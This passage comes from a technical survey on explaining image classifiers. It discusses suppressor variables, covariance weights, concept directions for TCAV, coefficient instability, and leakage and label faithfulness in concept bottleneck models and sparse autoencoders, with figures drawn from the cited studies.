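| Zebra, under trees | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Horse, even light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse, under trees | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The horse under trees has a higher texture score than the zebra in even light. Subtracting the shadow score puts the zebra first, so shadow gets a coefficient of −1 for "zebra". Shadows are equally common in both classes, but a user would naturally conclude from this coefficient that the classifier treats shadows as a sign of horses.

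*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical example. Suppose a physiological marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. A model diagnoses more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees the model's coefficient for sex may wrongly infer that sex affects the risk of disease.

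A suppressor can have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first input has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second only 0.04, yet the best classifier gives the second twice the weight of the first. Together, the two inputs reach a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

Standardising the scores limits the suppressor's coefficient. In a least-squares fit with two standardised inputs, this coefficient equals, in magnitude, the other input's coefficient multiplied by the correlation between them, so it is always smaller. In that example, the ratio of the suppressor's coefficient to the other falls from 2 to about 0.43.

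A dictionary with many split patterns can undo this benefit. Suppose ten texture patterns measure stripes but also respond to the same shadows. The weight for stripes is spread across all ten, while the single shadow pattern has to cancel the effect of shadows on every one of them. If stripes, shadow and each texture score's own noise have equal variance, the standardised shadow coefficient is almost six times as large as any texture coefficient. A sparsity penalty is unlikely to remove the shadow pattern, because the predictions get worse without it.

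### Multiplying by the covariance

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between backward and forward models. A backward model computes the signal from the measurements, as a classifier does, and its weights are a filter. A forward model describes how the signal appears in the measurements, and its weights are usually called an activation pattern. The term "covariance weights" is less confusing when "pattern" already means a visual feature.

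Their remedy converts a filter $w$ into covariance weights $c$:

$$c = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}, \qquad c_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\hat s = w^\top x$ is the classifier's output. In the suppressor example, let the signal and the disturbance have variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$. Then

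$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing by the output's variance, $\sigma_s^2$, gives covariance weights of 1 for texture and 0 for shadow. If standardised scores are uncorrelated, their covariance weights are proportional to their coefficients, and it is safe to read the coefficients directly.

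The covariance weights also remove the ambiguity about duplicates, because they depend on the classifier only through its output. But they give full weight to a score the classifier doesn't use if that score varies with one it does use. The table compares the two sets of weights in three cases where the output equals the signal $s$. In the last row, $e$ is random noise.

| Inputs | Coefficients | Covariance weights |
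|---|---|---|
| Duplicates: $x_1 = s$, $x_2 = s$ | Any two numbers that add up to 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Suppressor: $x_1 = s + d$, $x_2 = d$ | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| Unused companion: $x_1 = s$, $x_2 = s + e$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Covariance weights may reveal little about the classifier. Haufe and colleagues note that for ordinary least squares, replacing the classifier's output with the true labels gives exactly the same weights. The calculation then compares each score separately with the class, which does not require a classifier.

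### Tests with a known answer

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested explanation methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal occupied the upper-left and lower-left corners, so any importance assigned to the right half of the image was a mistake. An unrelated disturbance occupied the upper-left and upper-right corners, and correlated noise affected every pixel. They trained logistic regressions on 100 such datasets at each of several signal strengths and checked whether each method ranked the pixels with class signal above the others.

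At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but their weights still highlighted the upper-right corner, which contained no class signal. LIME and permutation importance also highlighted it, and both had an AUC of only about 0.6. Permutation importance, which shuffles one input across images and measures how much worse the predictions become, even scored this corner higher than the lower-left corner, where the signal was free of the disturbance. SHAP did moderately well, and the covariance weights were close to perfect.

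Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the same result with formulas. They consider two inputs whose noise has correlation $\rho$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Only the first input is related to the class. The weights of the best possible classifier satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\rho\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

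so the unrelated input has a weight of zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. Its permutation importance is proportional to $\rho^2\sigma_1^2$. A simple version of the deletion test, which removes an input by setting its weight to zero, also credits it. Deletion tests therefore cannot expose a suppressor, since removing one really does harm the predictions.

In both papers, an input can be important only if it is statistically related to the class. Covariance weights measure that relation, and the benchmark images came from the kind of forward model the method assumes, so the method's near-perfect score was to be expected. The other methods may still have described the classifier correctly. Their results show that a highlighted input may have nothing to do with the class.

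*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the remedy to non-linear classifiers. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear surrogate around one image, as LIME does. It then computes the covariance between the inputs and the surrogate's output over the training images, giving more weight to images similar to the one being explained.

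In a small example, the inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class depends on the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best classifier uses the sign of

$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$$

The slope of $f$ with respect to $x_3$ is $x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3$, which is rarely zero. Gradients and LIME therefore assign importance to the disturbance, whereas PatternLocal assigns it exactly zero.

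On larger artificial images containing simple block shapes, PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods whenever the task was non-linear. But when the shapes moved in correlated noise, two standard edge-detection filters matched or beat PatternLocal without using the classifier. They lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, which have fewer clear edges.

Gjølbye and colleagues warn that PatternLocal needs representative training data and may fail on natural photographs, because the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. This should be less of a problem for pattern scores, since a stripe score measures stripes wherever they appear.

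### The direction of a concept

The same distinction applies to the linear probes behind TCAV, which takes a probe's weight vector as the direction of "more striped". Training chooses those weights to separate striped images from others, so they also cancel disturbances. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that the resulting vector can point well away from the direction in which activations move when the concept appears. They recommend covariance weights instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, these point along the difference between two averages:

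$$d = \bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{without}}$$

TCAV's conclusion can depend on whether the concept direction comes from a probe's weights or a difference of means. Pahde and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional classifier with weights $(1, -1)$ and a concept that moves activations along $(1, 1)$. The dot product of these vectors is zero, so the classifier is insensitive to the concept. The difference of means consistently produced this result, but the result from the probe's weights varied with the angle of the disturbance. For example, if the disturbance tilts the probe's weights to $(1, 0)$, the dot product becomes 1, and the concept appears to raise the class score.

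To test real networks, the researchers added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened x-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. They found the true direction by comparing activations with and without each change. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, an older image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, while the probe better separated the two sets of images.

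Each class of cartoon bird had one defining part, so the networks had to use those parts and TCAV should have detected strong sensitivity to them. TCAV gave the maximum score for all three networks tested when it used the difference of means, but for only one when it used probes.

Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks to ignore the timestamp, using each kind of vector to represent it. The share of VGG16's heatmap that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 54–60% with various probes and to 26% with the difference of means. For a ResNet-18, the difference of means raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 54% to 73%, compared with at most 60% for the probes, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. On the brightened x-rays, two of the probes worked clearly better than the difference of means for the ResNet-18. So although the difference of means estimates the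 concept's direction better, it does not always produce a better correction.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found a larger effect with photographs of land birds and waterbirds. They trained a linear head with a penalty for relying on the background and measured its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Accuracy was about 61% when the penalty used the vector that best detects the background, and above 95% when it used the difference of means.

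The paper also applies the distinction between filters and directions to sparse autoencoders. The encoder weights are a filter that detects a pattern, while the decoder weights give the direction in which the pattern appears in the activations. The formula for rewriting a network's own head, $v_k \cdot d_j$, uses decoder directions and so avoids treating a filter as a direction.

Probes remain useful for scoring. Pahde and colleagues note that a concept bottleneck relies on detecting whether a concept is present, which a probe's weights are optimised to do. A developer can reasonably compute the stripe score with a probe and use the difference of means to study what happens when stripes are added.

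### When a coefficient is still the right answer

Defenders of coefficients can reply that the shadow coefficient of −1 is correct, because the logit falls by 1 when the shadow score rises by 1 and the texture score stays the same. The covariance weight, which is zero, instead measures whether shadow scores tend to be higher in images with a higher logit.

A user who overwrites a single score in a concept bottleneck model needs the coefficient, because it gives the exact effect on the logit of a linear head. Covariance weights are better for learning about the subject matter, such as which tissue patterns accompany a cancer. A pathologist using them would not be misled into studying a pattern that only corrects for differences in staining.

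Neither gives the effect of changing something in the photograph. Shadows cannot fall on the animal without affecting both scores in the example. If a shadow adds 2 to each, the effect on the logit is

$$(+1)\times 2 + (-1)\times 2 = 0$$

The shadow coefficient makes the classifier insensitive to the lighting. In general, an edit changes the logit by $\sum_j w_j \Delta s_j$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient of pattern $j$ and $\Delta s_j$ is the change in its score. The sum includes every score the edit changes, and finding it requires an edited image or a matched pair.

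The covariance weight happens to be right for shadow, but it can be wrong for other patterns. If zebras usually stand in grass and the classifier's coefficient for grass is zero, grass still gets a positive covariance weight, even though removing it from the photograph would not change the logit if the other scores stayed the same.

Matched pairs of images can separate features that usually occur together. Fel, Kowal and colleagues placed the same 64 birds on both land and water backgrounds and averaged the differences in activations. In an unmatched collection where most of the striped images show animals, the difference in mean activations between striped and unstriped images will include some of what distinguishes animals from other things.

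### Instability when the model is refitted

Correlated scores also make coefficients change from one training run to the next. For two standardised scores in a linear regression with the elastic-net penalty, the difference between the coefficients, when both are positive, is

$$w_1 - w_2 = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{1 - \rho + \lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores' correlations with the outcome and $\rho$ is now the correlation between the two scores. When $\rho$ is close to 1, the denominator is tiny, so the formula magnifies small differences between $r_1$ and $r_2$.

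Suppose $\rho$ is 0.99, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and $\alpha$ has its usual value of 0.99. If $r_1$ is 0.605 and $r_2$ is 0.600, the coefficients are 0.48 and 0.03. With 500 images, a difference of 0.005 between the correlations could easily be due to chance. Another sample might reverse it, which would swap the coefficients but leave their sum at 0.51. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives the L2 part more influence and changes the coefficients to 0.31 and 0.23, making them more stable but less sparse.

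A larger sample does not help separate the effects of two features that always occur together. Fel, Kowal and colleagues trained classifiers on 2,066 images in which every land bird had a land background and every waterbird had a water background, so either the bird or the background was enough to predict the label. A classifier trained in the ordinary way correctly classified only 51.6% of the test images with the worst combination of bird and background. Penalising its reliance on the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, with the same training labels. Two classifiers can therefore fit the training data equally well while relying on very different features, and a list of coefficients explains only the classifier it comes from.

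The simplest way to deal with unstable coefficients is to group highly correlated patterns and report their combined contribution to each image. For duplicates, the data determine this combined contribution but not the individual coefficients. Grouping also works for the suppressor, since texture and shadow together contribute exactly $s$. Adding the coefficients instead would give $1 - 1 = 0$ and make the pair look irrelevant. The drawback is that grouping can combine patterns that represent different things. For example, a group called "waterbird or water" would hide from an auditor whether the classifier relies on the bird or the background.

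Stability selection refits the sparse model on many random halves of the images and keeps the patterns that receive a non-zero coefficient in most of the fits. This removes patterns selected by chance, but it can also reject good ones. If two near-duplicates each appear in half of the fits, both may miss the threshold even though every fit includes one of them. Counting how often any member of a group of near-duplicates appears prevents this error.

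A bootstrap interval is computed by repeatedly drawing a new set of images from the original set, with repeats allowed, and refitting the model each time. For two near-duplicates, the intervals for the separate coefficients might run from 0 to 3 while the interval for their sum runs from 2.9 to 3.1, so the sum is more reliable than either coefficient. But the penalty shrinks coefficients towards zero in every refit, and the interval does not correct for that. The interval also leaves out the instability of the dictionary unless each round repeats the pattern discovery. This matters for sparse autoencoders, whose patterns changed considerably between runs in the *Archetypal SAE* experiments.

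None of these methods removes a suppressor. The shadow score improves predictions in nearly every sample, so stability selection keeps it and its bootstrap interval stays close to −1. A user can detect a suppressor by comparing its coefficient with its covariance weight. A large coefficient with a covariance weight near zero suggests that the pattern is correcting another score.

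## Whether a pattern means what its label says

A coefficient of +3.0 for stripes explains a decision only if the stripe score measures stripes. The score might respond to dry grass instead, which would make its label unfaithful. Or it might respond to stripes but also carry information about the animal that stripes do not imply, which is called leakage. Neither fault necessarily lowers the classifier's accuracy, and leakage usually raises it, so a developer who checks only accuracy can miss both.

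### How a concept score leaks

Take two invented bird species, A and B, that both have yellow beaks. Knowing that a bird has a yellow beak does not help to tell them apart. But a concept layer outputs a number, and it computes that number from activations that differ between the species in many ways. Suppose the beak score is 0.95 for photographs of A and 0.75 for photographs of B. A person would read both as "yellow beak". A linear head trained on the species labels can get more out of them by learning

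$$\ell_A - \ell_B = 40\,s_{\text{beak}} - 34$$

The difference is +4 for A and −4 for B, so the head gives the right species a probability of 98%. Its explanation would list the yellow beak as the reason for choosing A over B, although both species have one. If a user sees that the beak of a B is plainly yellow and corrects its score from 0.75 to 1, the difference becomes +6 and the prediction wrongly switches to A.

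Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores give about the class once the true concepts are known:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Here $y$ is the class, $c$ the true concepts, $\hat c$ the scores, and $H$ the entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty. If A and B are equally common, the true beak label leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species and the score removes it, so the leakage is one bit. To estimate leakage in a real model, the researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compare their losses. On synthetic data, the estimate generally fell as they reduced the leakage they had built in, but it was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true leakage.

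Two 2021 papers, one by Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues and the other by Anita Mahinpei and colleagues, first demonstrated leakage. According to Makonnen and colleagues, the papers showed that leakage occurs when the true concepts do not determine the class, as with A and B. Mahinpei's group also rounded the scores to 0 or 1, which weakened leakage but did not eliminate it. A rounded score can still leak information through its errors. If the concept layer wrongly scores most photographs of B as 0, the head can use that error to recognise the species.

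### Random concepts

A large set of scores can leak far more than a single one, even if none of the scores means anything. Suppose a backbone has only two activations and the original logit equals the first, $a_1$. Someone mixes the activations with arbitrary weights and calls the results "furry" and "metallic":

$$s_{\text{furry}} = a_1 + 2a_2, \qquad s_{\text{metallic}} = 3a_1 - a_2$$

A linear head can recover the original logit exactly, because

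$$\tfrac{1}{7}\,s_{\text{furry}} + \tfrac{2}{7}\,s_{\text{metallic}} = a_1$$

The classifier is as accurate as before, and its explanation would rank "metallic" above "furry".

Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. They draw the weights of $k$ concepts at random from a normal distribution, on a backbone with $d$ activations, and ask how well a linear head on those concepts can imitate any linear head on the activations. The expected squared error satisfies

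$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2 & k<d\\[4pt] 0 & k\ge d\end{cases}$$

where $w$ holds the original head's weights for one class and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The head on random concepts can reproduce any weight vector that is a combination of the $k$ random directions. On average, those directions capture a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, and the error comes from the rest. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 activations, 1,024 random concepts halve the bound and 2,048 bring the error to zero.

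Fewer random concepts may be enough in practice. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the activations vary along only $m$ directions, $m$ random concepts are sufficient to recover the original predictions exactly. This holds even if the scores pass through a reversible function such as tanh. On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, concept models built with published methods were only slightly more accurate than models using the same number of random concepts.

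The theorem assumes a dense head, free to use every concept. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose a sparse head as the remedy, and compare models with an average of five coefficients per class:

| Backbone and images | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, birds | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
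| ResNet-18, birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

On ImageNet, the sparsity limit separates real concepts from random ones, but on birds with the ResNet-18, random concepts beat label-free CBM by 15 points and come within seven points of VLG-CBM. That backbone had already trained on the same 200 species, so its activations probably group the photographs by species, and almost any mixture of them carries information about the species. A sparse head is weak protection against meaningless concepts when the network has already learned the classes, and people often want to explain such networks.

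### Labels supplied by other models

Random concepts are an extreme case, since no developer would present them as an explanation. But many developers train concept layers on labels that no person has checked. LaBo, label-free CBM and VLG-CBM all use a language model to list visual features for each class, then obtain the concept labels in different ways.

LaBo selects a subset of the listed phrases and uses CLIP's similarity between image and phrase directly as the concept score. Label-free CBM trains a layer on another backbone to reproduce such similarities, so the finished classifier does not need CLIP. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a given phrase, and counts a concept as present if the detector finds at least one box with enough confidence. VLG-CBM also drops concepts that the detector never finds, which removes invisible ones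 such as "loud music", and adds crops of the boxes to the training images.

VLG-CBM saves computation by using the detector to check each image only for the concepts listed for its class. If the language model lists "red crown" for just one woodpecker species, the detector can mark a red crown only in photographs of that species, so learning the concept is nearly the same task as learning the species.

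*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* tested how much this matters by replacing each concept name with a random short word from a dictionary, preceded by "bird" so that the detector would still find some matches (for example, "bird pizza"). The number of concepts and their assignment to classes stayed the same. With these names, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy on birds with only one or two concepts contributing to each prediction, so the meaning of the concepts made almost no difference. The fact that VLG-CBM's explanations are short is therefore poor evidence that they are good, since a concept that works as a species detector can identify the species without other concepts.

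The researchers then had the detector look for every concept in every image. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts, and the usual trade-off between accuracy and short explanations returned. With about five contributing concepts, VLG-CBM's real concepts reached 69.1%, against 76.7% for the original network. So most of the near-perfect imitation had come from assigning labels by class. But random words were still only slightly less accurate than real concepts, which suggests that the meaning of these labels contributed little to their usefulness.

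The paper's own system, the mechanistic concept bottleneck model, was clearly more accurate than its random-word version when three to five concepts contributed, but the two were about equally accurate with ten or more. So the model's accuracy at five concepts, unlike its accuracy at ten or more, is some evidence that the concepts carry real content.

GPT-4.1 supplies the labels, and the researchers checked its accuracy by comparing its answers with human annotations for 293 bird attributes. It agreed with the annotations 69.5% of the time when it saw 25 photographs at once along with reference images, as it does in the pipeline. Agreement rose to 74.0% when it saw one photograph at a time, but labelling ImageNet that way would have cost 25 times as much. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, since a single non-expert judged each attribute and "red belly" and "rufous belly"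 are easy to confuse. Even so, a concept layer trained on labels like these inherits many errors.

### Shifted examples and systematic errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues study which errors are harmful. They call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the images the classifier will be used on, and they identify two reasons why a layer may not be faithful.

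One is a shift between datasets. A developer who wants a stripe score for animals may train it on a ready-made collection of striped fabrics and wallpaper. The meaning of "striped" is the same in both, but the images look different, and a boundary that separates striped from plain fabric may separate animals badly. The researchers adapt a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac12\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda$$

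$J_{\text{task}}$ is the concept error on the classifier's own images and $J_{\text{aux}}$ the error on the ready-made collection. The term $\Omega$ allows for limited sample size, and $\lambda$ is the error of the best layer that could serve both collections, which the researchers take to be negligible. That leaves $\hat d$, the distance between the collections. To estimate it, they train a classifier to guess which collection an image comes from. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, then

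$$\hat d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$$

The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. A developer can calculate it without concept labels for the new images. Across pairs of synthetic datasets, its correlation with the increase in concept error was above 0.9. The correlation was above 0.85 in a comparison of bird photographs with Broden, a general collection of annotated images, though two collections allow only a few pairings.

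The other source of trouble is systematic error in labels from vision-language models, which relate images to text. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be the label such a model gives image $x$, $c^*(x)$ the true one, and $f_j(x)$ the backbone's $j$-th activation. For a standard linear concept layer, training on the model's labels gives the same result as training on the true ones if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,f_j(x)\big]=0 \quad\text{for every } j$$

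The condition holds if the labels are correct, or if their errors are unrelated to anything in the activations, because such errors average out. It fails if a model labels images "boat" whenever they contain water. The activations also encode water, so the layer learns a "boat" score that measures water.

The researchers measured the consequences on Elements, a synthetic dataset whose objects have known shapes, colours and textures, such as a red striped square. The concept models classified pictures of a single object, using a small frozen backbone that had learned to identify objects in pictures containing several. Guessing would give about 3% accuracy. For each model, the researchers compared two heads on the same concept scores. They fitted one to the class labels, as usual. The other, the oracle head, applied the correct rule from concepts to classes, so it could succeed only if the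 scores measured the concepts they were labelled with.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Fitted head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, single objects | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all show the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one showing the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
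| True labels with 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (label-free CBM) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The fitted heads are almost perfectly accurate in every row, so their accuracy doesn't show which concept scores to trust. The oracle heads' accuracy ranges from 4% to 100%. As the theory predicts, randomly flipping a quarter of the labels does almost no harm, while the vision-language models' systematic errors do a lot of harm.

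Concept accuracy can mislead as well. Grounding DINO's concept layer gets 85% of concepts right, yet the oracle head classifies poorly from its output. The detector seldom found the concepts in these pictures, but each picture shows only a few of the possible concepts, so a layer that mostly marks them absent is often right. In the second row, only 70% of the yes-or-no predictions are correct, but the oracle head reaches 99%, probably because the scores rank the concepts correctly and only the threshold is wrong.

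The researchers suggest comparing labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO does best on this measure, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but it also produced by far the worst oracle accuracy. The differences in correlation are tiny, and the measure ignores how large the errors are, so on its own it is a poor basis for choosing a labelling model.

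The synthetic test used geometric shapes on a white background, which look nothing like the photographs Grounding DINO trained on, so the 4% figure does not predict how well the model would do on animals or furniture. The oracle head is also strict because it cannot compensate for a score that is correct apart from its scale, whereas a fitted head can legitimately do so with a different coefficient. On real bird photographs, the researchers again found that the errors of all three labelling models correlated with the activations, while random errors did not. They had no oracle result there to show how much harm the correlated errors did.

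The experiment also shows that leakage and unfaithful labels are separate problems. With true labels from single objects, the scores made no errors, but a standard leakage measure showed that the fitted head was still using extra information in the scores. The oracle head's rule is fixed, so it cannot use extra information, but it failed when the scores were wrong. A developer who finds no leakage therefore still has to check the labels.

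### Good predictions from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues made a similar comparison using human annotations as the standard. They gave every model the same expert vocabulary, so that any difference would come from the labels rather than the choice of concepts. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated scenes, to predict the recorded gender of celebrities from 39 facial attributes, and to identify the 200 bird species from 112 attributes.

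To measure leakage, they first sorted the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. They then trained one linear classifier to predict the class from the true labels of the first few concepts, and another to predict it from the model's scores for the same concepts. Concepts barely related to the class should help neither classifier much, so if the second does better, the scores contain information beyond the true labels. They repeated this as they added concepts and averaged the gaps in performance, with 0 meaning no leakage and 1 the maximum.

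| Images | Concept labels | Class prediction (F1) | Concept quality (AUC) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes | Expert | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Generated scenes | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Generated scenes | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Celebrities | Expert | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Celebrities | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Celebrities | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
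| Birds | Expert | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

F1 combines the precision and recall of the class predictions, and 1 is perfect. Many of the concept scores are below 0.5, the AUC that guessing normally gives, so they are safer for comparing models than for judging any one of them. On celebrities, label-free CBM predicts the class better than the model trained on expert labels, but its concept scores are much worse.

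Expert labels do not prevent leakage either. The model trained on them scored 0.41 on celebrities, and "big lips" and "bald" appeared to contribute the most.

The Grounding DINO labels that VLG-CBM uses for its concepts matched human labels with 97% precision and 90% recall on birds, but both figures were only about 55% on celebrities. Labels from a vision-language model can therefore be accurate enough for one task but too inaccurate for another, and a developer needs at least a sample of human annotations to check them.

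Differences in vocabulary and measurement may explain why leakage was nearly absent on birds despite the result of the random-word experiment. Each of Debole and colleagues' 112 attributes applies to many species, so a concept could not turn into a detector for one species as easily as it could with a list written class by class. Their measure also counts only what the scores add to the human annotations, which already identify the species well in this dataset.

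### Whether the score looks in the right place

A concept score can be correct even when it is based on a different feature. If long beaks and webbed feet always occur in the same species, for example, a layer can score the beak from the feet. Alshami and colleagues checked for this in CBM-Bench by testing six kinds of concept bottleneck, trained on human annotations, on bird images and two collections with marked object parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. Five of the six models got at least 95% of concepts right on all three.

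One test measures how much of a concept's saliency heatmap falls on the region where annotators marked the concept. With Grad-CAM, a common type of heatmap, the averages were 26–40% for birds, 11–17% for PartImageNet and 6–7% for Pascal-Part. A coarse heatmap can easily miss small parts, and a sharper variant raised the figure for birds to 53–68%. But the figure for Pascal-Part remained below 10%, so the heatmap alone is unlikely to explain the poor result there.

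Another test uses synthetic pictures of birds instead of heatmaps. In each picture, one attribute differs from what the species normally has. The models detected the new attribute in 28–34% of cases, which is below chance, and detected the absence of the usual one in 50–61%. This is consistent with the models recognising the species first and then predicting the attributes that normally go with it. A head trained on such scores would give a circular explanation, because the concepts are supposed to explain how the classifier recognised the species.

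PartImageNet shows most clearly how much leakage can add. It has 158 classes and only 40 part labels, many of them shared by a large number of classes. A classifier given the true yes-or-no part labels classifies only about 12% of images correctly. The three models with graded scores reached 71–75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network, and their concept accuracy was at least 98%. Most of their classification accuracy must therefore have come from information that the part labels do not contain.

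The benchmark's leakage score would not necessarily reveal the full extent of this. It compares how much each predicted concept and its true counterpart tell about the class:

$$\text{leakage of concept } j = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(y;\hat c_j) - I(y;c_j)\}}{H(y)}$$

Here $\hat c_j$ is the predicted concept, $c_j$ is the true one, and $I$ is how much knowing a concept reduces uncertainty about the class. The score averages leakage over individual concepts, so it can stay low even when 40 small leaks add up to a large one.

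### Patterns that nobody defined

A pattern found by an algorithm has no true label to compare its score with. A developer can only test whether the pattern is consistent enough to name and whether the name predicts when the pattern appears.

Alshami and colleagues applied the first kind of test to five models that learn without concept annotations, three of them based on sparse autoencoders. They took the image regions responsible for each pattern's score and measured how similar these looked from one image to the next. Similarity was low for all five models, particularly on the two datasets with small parts. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns a series of nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, had the highest average similarity.

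The researchers also tested whether patterns mix several meanings, and the answer depended on the measure. An existing method has a vision-language model describe a pattern's regions in words and counts how varied the descriptions are. By that method, all five models had many mixed patterns. The researchers' own measure compares the regions visually, testing whether those in the 15 highest-scoring images fall into clearly separate groups. By this measure, the two models with Matryoshka autoencoders had few mixed patterns, and the models without autoencoders had the most. Both measures correlated with people's judgements in a user study, the visual one more strongly. Neither measure tests whether a pattern's label is correct, so a consistent pattern can still be mislabelled.

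Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether a description predicts the score. They adapted a procedure from research on language models:

1. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4 by 4 grid laid over the image.
2. A language model reads the captions and pattern scores for five images with high scores, and writes down what the pattern seems to respond to.
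3. A language model receives that description and the captions of ten new images, five with high scores and five random, and predicts the score of each cell.
4. The correlation between predicted and actual scores is the pattern's interpretability score.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the description fully captures the pattern. The study trained 27 sparse autoencoders, one for each combination of three autoencoder types, three backbones and three image collections. All of them reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89–99% of the variance, but their average interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The lowest score came from a TopK autoencoder trained on bird photographs, which explained 95% of the variance.

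Other popular measures of autoencoder quality, such as sparsity and how distinct the pattern directions are, did not correlate strongly with the interpretability score. A separate measure of whether a pattern responds to similar-looking images did not either. Good reconstruction or high sparsity is therefore not a reliable sign that the patterns have clear meanings.

The low scores may exaggerate the problem. Captions lose visual detail, and an error by the captioner or the language model lowers the score of even a clear pattern. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so the procedure does measure something. In a survey, 16 people performed the same task for two patterns, "branches" and "water". Their results correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but with only 14 usable images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The autoencoders also worked on small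 patches of images, whereas earlier ones trained on whole images, as most concept bottlenecks require, scored considerably better on the measure of similar-looking images.

### Reducing leakage, or accepting it

The most direct remedy is to use hard scores, which round each concept to yes or no before it reaches the head. The beak scores of A and B would then be identical, so the head could no longer use them to tell the species apart. In CBM-Bench, models with hard scores leaked almost nothing on any dataset, and each predicted concept corresponded more closely to a single true concept.

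How much accuracy the hard models lose depends on how well the concepts cover the task. On birds, hard models reached 72–73%, about the same as the soft models and the ordinary network. On Pascal-Part they reached 52–70%, compared with 80–83% for soft models. On PartImageNet they dropped to 9–10%, which is too low for a working classifier but accurately reflects what 40 part labels can do and shows that the developer should look for more concepts.

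Sparse heads lose less accuracy but also give less protection. They make it harder to rebuild the activations from many meaningless scores, as the ImageNet comparison with random concepts shows, but they can't stop a single concept from acting as a class detector, which is how "bird pizza" succeeded with one or two concepts per prediction.

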